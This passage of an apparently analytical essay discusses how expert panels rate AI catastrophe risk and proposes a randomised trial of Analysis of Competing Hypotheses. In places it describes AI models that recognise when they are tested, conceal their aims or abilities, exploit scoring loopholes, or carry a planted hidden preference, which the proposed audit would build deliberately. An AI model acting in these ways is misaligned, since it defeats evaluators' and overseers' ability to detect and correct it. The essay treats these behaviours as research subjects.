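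An analyst might give each claim its own row, but at least two of the claims may overlap. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them. If the earlier assessments and the new one share a blind spot, the first and fourth claims could both be wrong for the same reason. The report lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

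METR's staff reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

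The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during that process.

Their doubt about detection is a doubt about diagnosticity, since Anthropic's methods might have found a low risk even if the real risk were higher. Suppose the probability that the risk is higher starts at 5 percent, and the methods would report a low risk 95 percent of the time if the risk were higher and 90 percent of the time if it were not. Reporting a low risk would then raise the probability of a higher one to 5.3 percent. If the two rates were swapped, the probability would fall to 4.7 percent. The finding barely changes the probability in either case, and a reviewer who can't say which case is real has no reason to be reassured by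 it.

Even so, agreeing with the rating was consistent, because the chance of a catastrophe depends on a model's capabilities as well as its aims. In an invented example, a 20 percent chance of misalignment and a 1 percent chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe give an overall risk of 0.2 percent. Swapping the two percentages gives the same risk. But if a more capable model comes out, with a 30 percent chance that it could cause a catastrophe if misaligned, the overall risk rises to 6 percent if the chance of misalignment is 20 percent, and to only 0.3 percent if it is 1 percent.

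Jurkovic and colleagues' view is closer to the first case, so it could go out of date quickly. Evidence about capabilities may also be incomplete, since a model that conceals its aims might conceal some of its abilities too. Anthropic lists this among its report's limitations. Public use offers a partial check because it doesn't depend on the company's own tests. In March, METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 without taking the model's public release into account. An analyst should therefore use one matrix for a model's aims and another for its abilities, and redo the second whenever a more capable model appears.

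## What the experiments predict for an AI risk panel, and how to test it

One large panel has already rated AI risks, though without ACH. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 finished all three. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons after each round, and can then change their answers. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

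On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of becoming catastrophic if companies and governments took no new precautions. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the procedure improved anyone's judgment. The experiments support several predictions about what would happen if a similar panel ranked its scenarios with an ACH matrix instead, though they support some much better than others.

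### Better lists of evidence, no better rankings

Panel members who use ACH will probably list more of the relevant evidence than colleagues who work in their own way, and be better at judging which items separate the scenarios, as happened in the UK trial. The advantage in listing evidence may only partly carry over, because the analysts in the trial copied their clues from a page and an AI risk panel would have to find its own. The advantage in judging evidence is more likely to carry over, but it may be smaller when nobody supplies exact percentages.

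ACH probably won't improve the panel's rankings, since it didn't improve rankings in the UK trial. In the experiment with a repeated clue, Karvetski and Mandel report that the average of the participants' answers was more accurate before they used ACH than after, and that the gap grew as more people's answers were averaged. A likely reason is that a shared method leads people to make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. A panel that publishes its average would then lose more accuracy from ACH than a single analyst would.

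The prediction is wrong if ACH users beat a control group by a worthwhile margin, say 0.3 standard deviations, on questions with known answers. A trial would confirm the prediction only if the confidence interval excluded a benefit that large.

### More parts, more probability

If a panel splits "a catastrophic attack using AI" into attacks by governments, criminals and terrorists, its probabilities for the three parts will probably add up to more than it would have given the whole. The UK analysts did this with the four tribes, whether or not they had used ACH. This result predicts that ACH will not prevent the error and may make it worse.

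Expertise may help a little. Mandel and colleagues cite research in which the best geopolitical forecasters were more coherent than ordinary ones on unrelated problems, but they also cite research that found unpacking effects in geopolitical assessments. People who study AI are sensitive to wording too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that different framings of one definition can shift estimates of advanced AI's arrival date by 10 to 15 years. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and human researchers checked it.

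The Delphi study can't settle the matter, because its risks overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities", with a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe, and "weapons and cyberattacks", with 21 percent. Nor did anyone ask the experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, that chance would be:

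1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85 percent

If the 18 always happened together or not at all, it would be 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high joint probability, but we can't tell from the published figures whether the experts' beliefs were coherent.

A fair test would ask a random half of the members for the probability of the whole event, such as any attack passing the threshold. The other half would give a probability for each part, such as each possible attacker carrying out the first attack to pass it. Asking about the first attack keeps the parts from overlapping, which the test requires. If the probabilities of the parts add up to about the probability of the whole, the prediction has failed.

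### Copied and worthless evidence

Panel members will probably count related safety tests as separate support, as ACH users did with the repeated clue. AI specialists may be more likely than those participants to recognise the overlap, but the matrix has no place to record it. To test this, researchers could give every member the report of a safety test and give half of them a second document that only summarises the same run. If the second document doesn't change the ACH users' probabilities, they have recognised the copy.

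Worthless evidence will probably still change the panel's ratings, though perhaps by less than it changed the public's in the graffiti experiment. Specialists probably also favour whichever possibility a statement mentions. To test this, half the panel could read that there is "a 50 percent chance that the model recognised the test", and the other half that there is "a 50 percent chance that it did not". If both halves give the same ratings, the prediction has failed.

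### Overruling the matrix

Some members will endorse a scenario that their own matrix doesn't rank first, as nine of the trained UK analysts did. A specialist with years in the field has even more reason than a new analyst to trust a hunch over the minuses in the matrix.

Something similar may have happened in the Delphi study, where overreliance on AI ranked eighth when experts chose their top concerns but twentieth when they rated severity. The comparison is loose, because experts rated severity only in their own fields but chose their concerns from the whole list. Some of a panel's departures from the matrix may also be ordinary inconsistency, which was common in the graffiti experiment whether or not participants used ACH.

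This prediction is wrong if at least 95 percent of members endorse the scenario that their matrix ranks first. Members who endorse a different scenario haven't necessarily made a mistake. To check, researchers could use questions with known answers and count how often the member was right and how often the matrix was.

### Disagreements that the evidence doesn't touch

The safest prediction is that members who disagreed at the start will still disagree at the end, because the matrix has no row for base rates. In spring 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records, spent eight weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a nearly permanent collapse by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.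 Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. A difference in values probably doesn't either, since *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of podcast interviews with leading optimists and pessimists, concludes that disputes about AI risk are mainly about causes and forecasts.

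Nobody in the 2023 project used ACH, but some arithmetic shows why a matrix would not have helped much. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12 percent is odds of about 1 to 832. Suppose both sides accept a new piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of catastrophe:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried member | 20% | 71% |
| Sceptic | 0.12% | 1.2% |

They agree completely about the evidence, yet the gap between their probabilities has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. The ratio of their odds is still about 208. Both would enter the same marks in the matrix, so comparing their matrices would not show why they disagree.

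Two extra questions might show why panel members disagree about a risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and how strong it is against. If two members give the same answers to both questions but put the risk at 2 and 30 percent, they probably started from different base rates.

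The prediction would be wrong if ACH users' odds moved closer together than a control group's. Researchers should measure this in odds because percentage points can make people who agree about the evidence appear to be moving apart.

### Why an AI panel might behave differently

The problem in the UK trial stated the base rates, but no such figures exist for most AI scenarios. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralisation, than about risks such as cybercrime. The lack of base rates weakens the case that ACH would harm accuracy, because an analyst loses less accuracy by leaving out an unknown base rate than by leaving out a correct one. It also strengthens the prediction about disagreement, since panel members will disagree more at the start.

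Few forecasts about AI risk have been resolved either. Only 38 of the 172 questions in the largest tournament on existential risk have known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On those, expert forecasters and specialists in each subject did about equally well, and both underestimated AI progress. Short-term results may also reveal little about the long term. Participants in the 2023 project looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds about 2100. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap. A trial can therefore show whether ACH helps with next year's events but leave its value for scenarios late in the century almost as uncertain as before.

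The UK analysts also had no stake in whether the captured man was a Conda. Many AI specialists have defended a position in public, which gives them a reason to protect it. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with an intellectual opponent whether either side had shifted its beliefs. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent no and 41 percent that it was complicated.

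Strong commitments could make ACH more useful, because there would be more bias for it to reduce. But they could also defeat it if experts rated the evidence for their own side generously, as participants in the Iowa experiment did, but to a greater degree. We can't tell from the experiments which effect would be greater, so their null results on bias are only a rough guide to such a panel.

Finally, the most important scenario may be one that nobody has listed. Saeri and colleagues gave their experts a fixed set of 24 risks and acknowledge that some catastrophes would not fit neatly into it. The prediction that ACH won't improve accuracy is weakest when panel members have to list the hypotheses themselves, because most of the experiments supplied them.

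### Three groups and two kinds of question

A trial could randomly assign experts to use ACH, to fill in a table of likelihoods with a row for base rates, or to work without a set method. All three groups should have the same evidence and amount of time. The first two would get half a day of training in their method, and the third would spend that time on background reading. The third group's instructions should not mention diagnostic evidence or rejected alternatives; the control group's instructions in the UK trial did. Researchers should also ask who already knows ACH, since some of the control group in the Iowa experiment did.

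Some of the questions would be forecasts that resolve within a year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of one-year forecasts, so the format is practical. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a panel that collects monthly forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers. Such a panel could host the trial. A suitable question might be how many times in 2027 developers or government institutes will report that a model affected outside systems during a test, with the answers "none", "one or two" and "three or more".

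The accuracy score for these forecasts should be the squared error. If a member gives an event a probability of 0.7, the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09, if it happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. Someone who really believes 0.7 can expect this average penalty for saying so:

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Claiming certainty would bring an average penalty of 0.30, so the honest answer does better. Under absolute error, which Mandel and colleagues used, the honest answer would do worse, with an average penalty of 0.42 compared with 0.30 for false certainty. This wasn't a problem in their trial because the correct answers were themselves probabilities.

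Comparing the groups on only a few forecasts would be risky, because the forecasts can all go wrong together. If AI advances faster than everyone expects, the group that happened to give higher probabilities will look more accurate on every question about progress. Forty questions spread over incidents, laws, spending and model abilities would be safer than ten about benchmark scores.

The other questions would be audits of AI models with known faults. Researchers might train 40 small models: 20 with no planted fault, 10 taught to exploit loopholes in their scoring, and 10 given a hidden preference, such as steering users towards one company's products. Participants would know these proportions, which would serve as base rates, and would judge several models drawn at random. The file on each model would report its test results and how often other models of each kind had produced the same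 results. It could also contain a copied test and a worthless statement, so that one exercise would check several of the predictions.

For a separate set of files, researchers would give participants no list of possible faults and count how many people named the real one. They could also add files on real accidents with the official conclusions removed, as Zhong and colleagues did to test language models, though experts might recognise famous cases.

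The answers to an audit are available the same day, and members can't copy them from a prediction market. But a planted fault may not resemble one that develops by itself. A small model trained to hide a preference for one brand is a poor substitute for a capable model that conceals its aims without having been deliberately trained to.

### Scores and numbers

Researchers should measure coherence by how far each set of probabilities in the members' original answers is from adding up to 1. They should score accuracy before and after correcting those totals, because the correction removed nearly all the difference between the groups in the UK trial. They should measure agreement by the spread of the members' odds on each question, and count closer agreement as an improvement only if accuracy doesn't fall, since a method could bring everyone to the same wrong answer.

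The trial needs about 175 people in each of its three groups, or 525 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two of them. If participants dropped out at the same rate as in the Delphi study, researchers would have to recruit about 670. The 214 experts who finished that study would make three groups of about 71, with only about a 43 percent chance of detecting the difference.

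A first round without any method would reduce the number of people needed. If accuracy in that round has a correlation of 0.5 with later accuracy, adjusting for it would remove a quarter of the variation, and 131 people per group would be enough. Researchers should also name the main comparison beforehand, preferably the accuracy of ACH against no method. Treating all three comparisons between groups as equally important would require a stricter test to limit false alarms, raising the number needed to about 233 per group without the first round.

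Even 393 AI experts would be hard to recruit for a day or more of work. Graduate students could try the audits first, which would expose confusing instructions and show how much people's scores vary. The students could not replace the experts, because the experiments with finished tables suggest that a fault common among people at a university can be fairly rare among professionals. The experts should then do the audits before the forecasts, so that researchers have their first expert results before committing to a year's wait.
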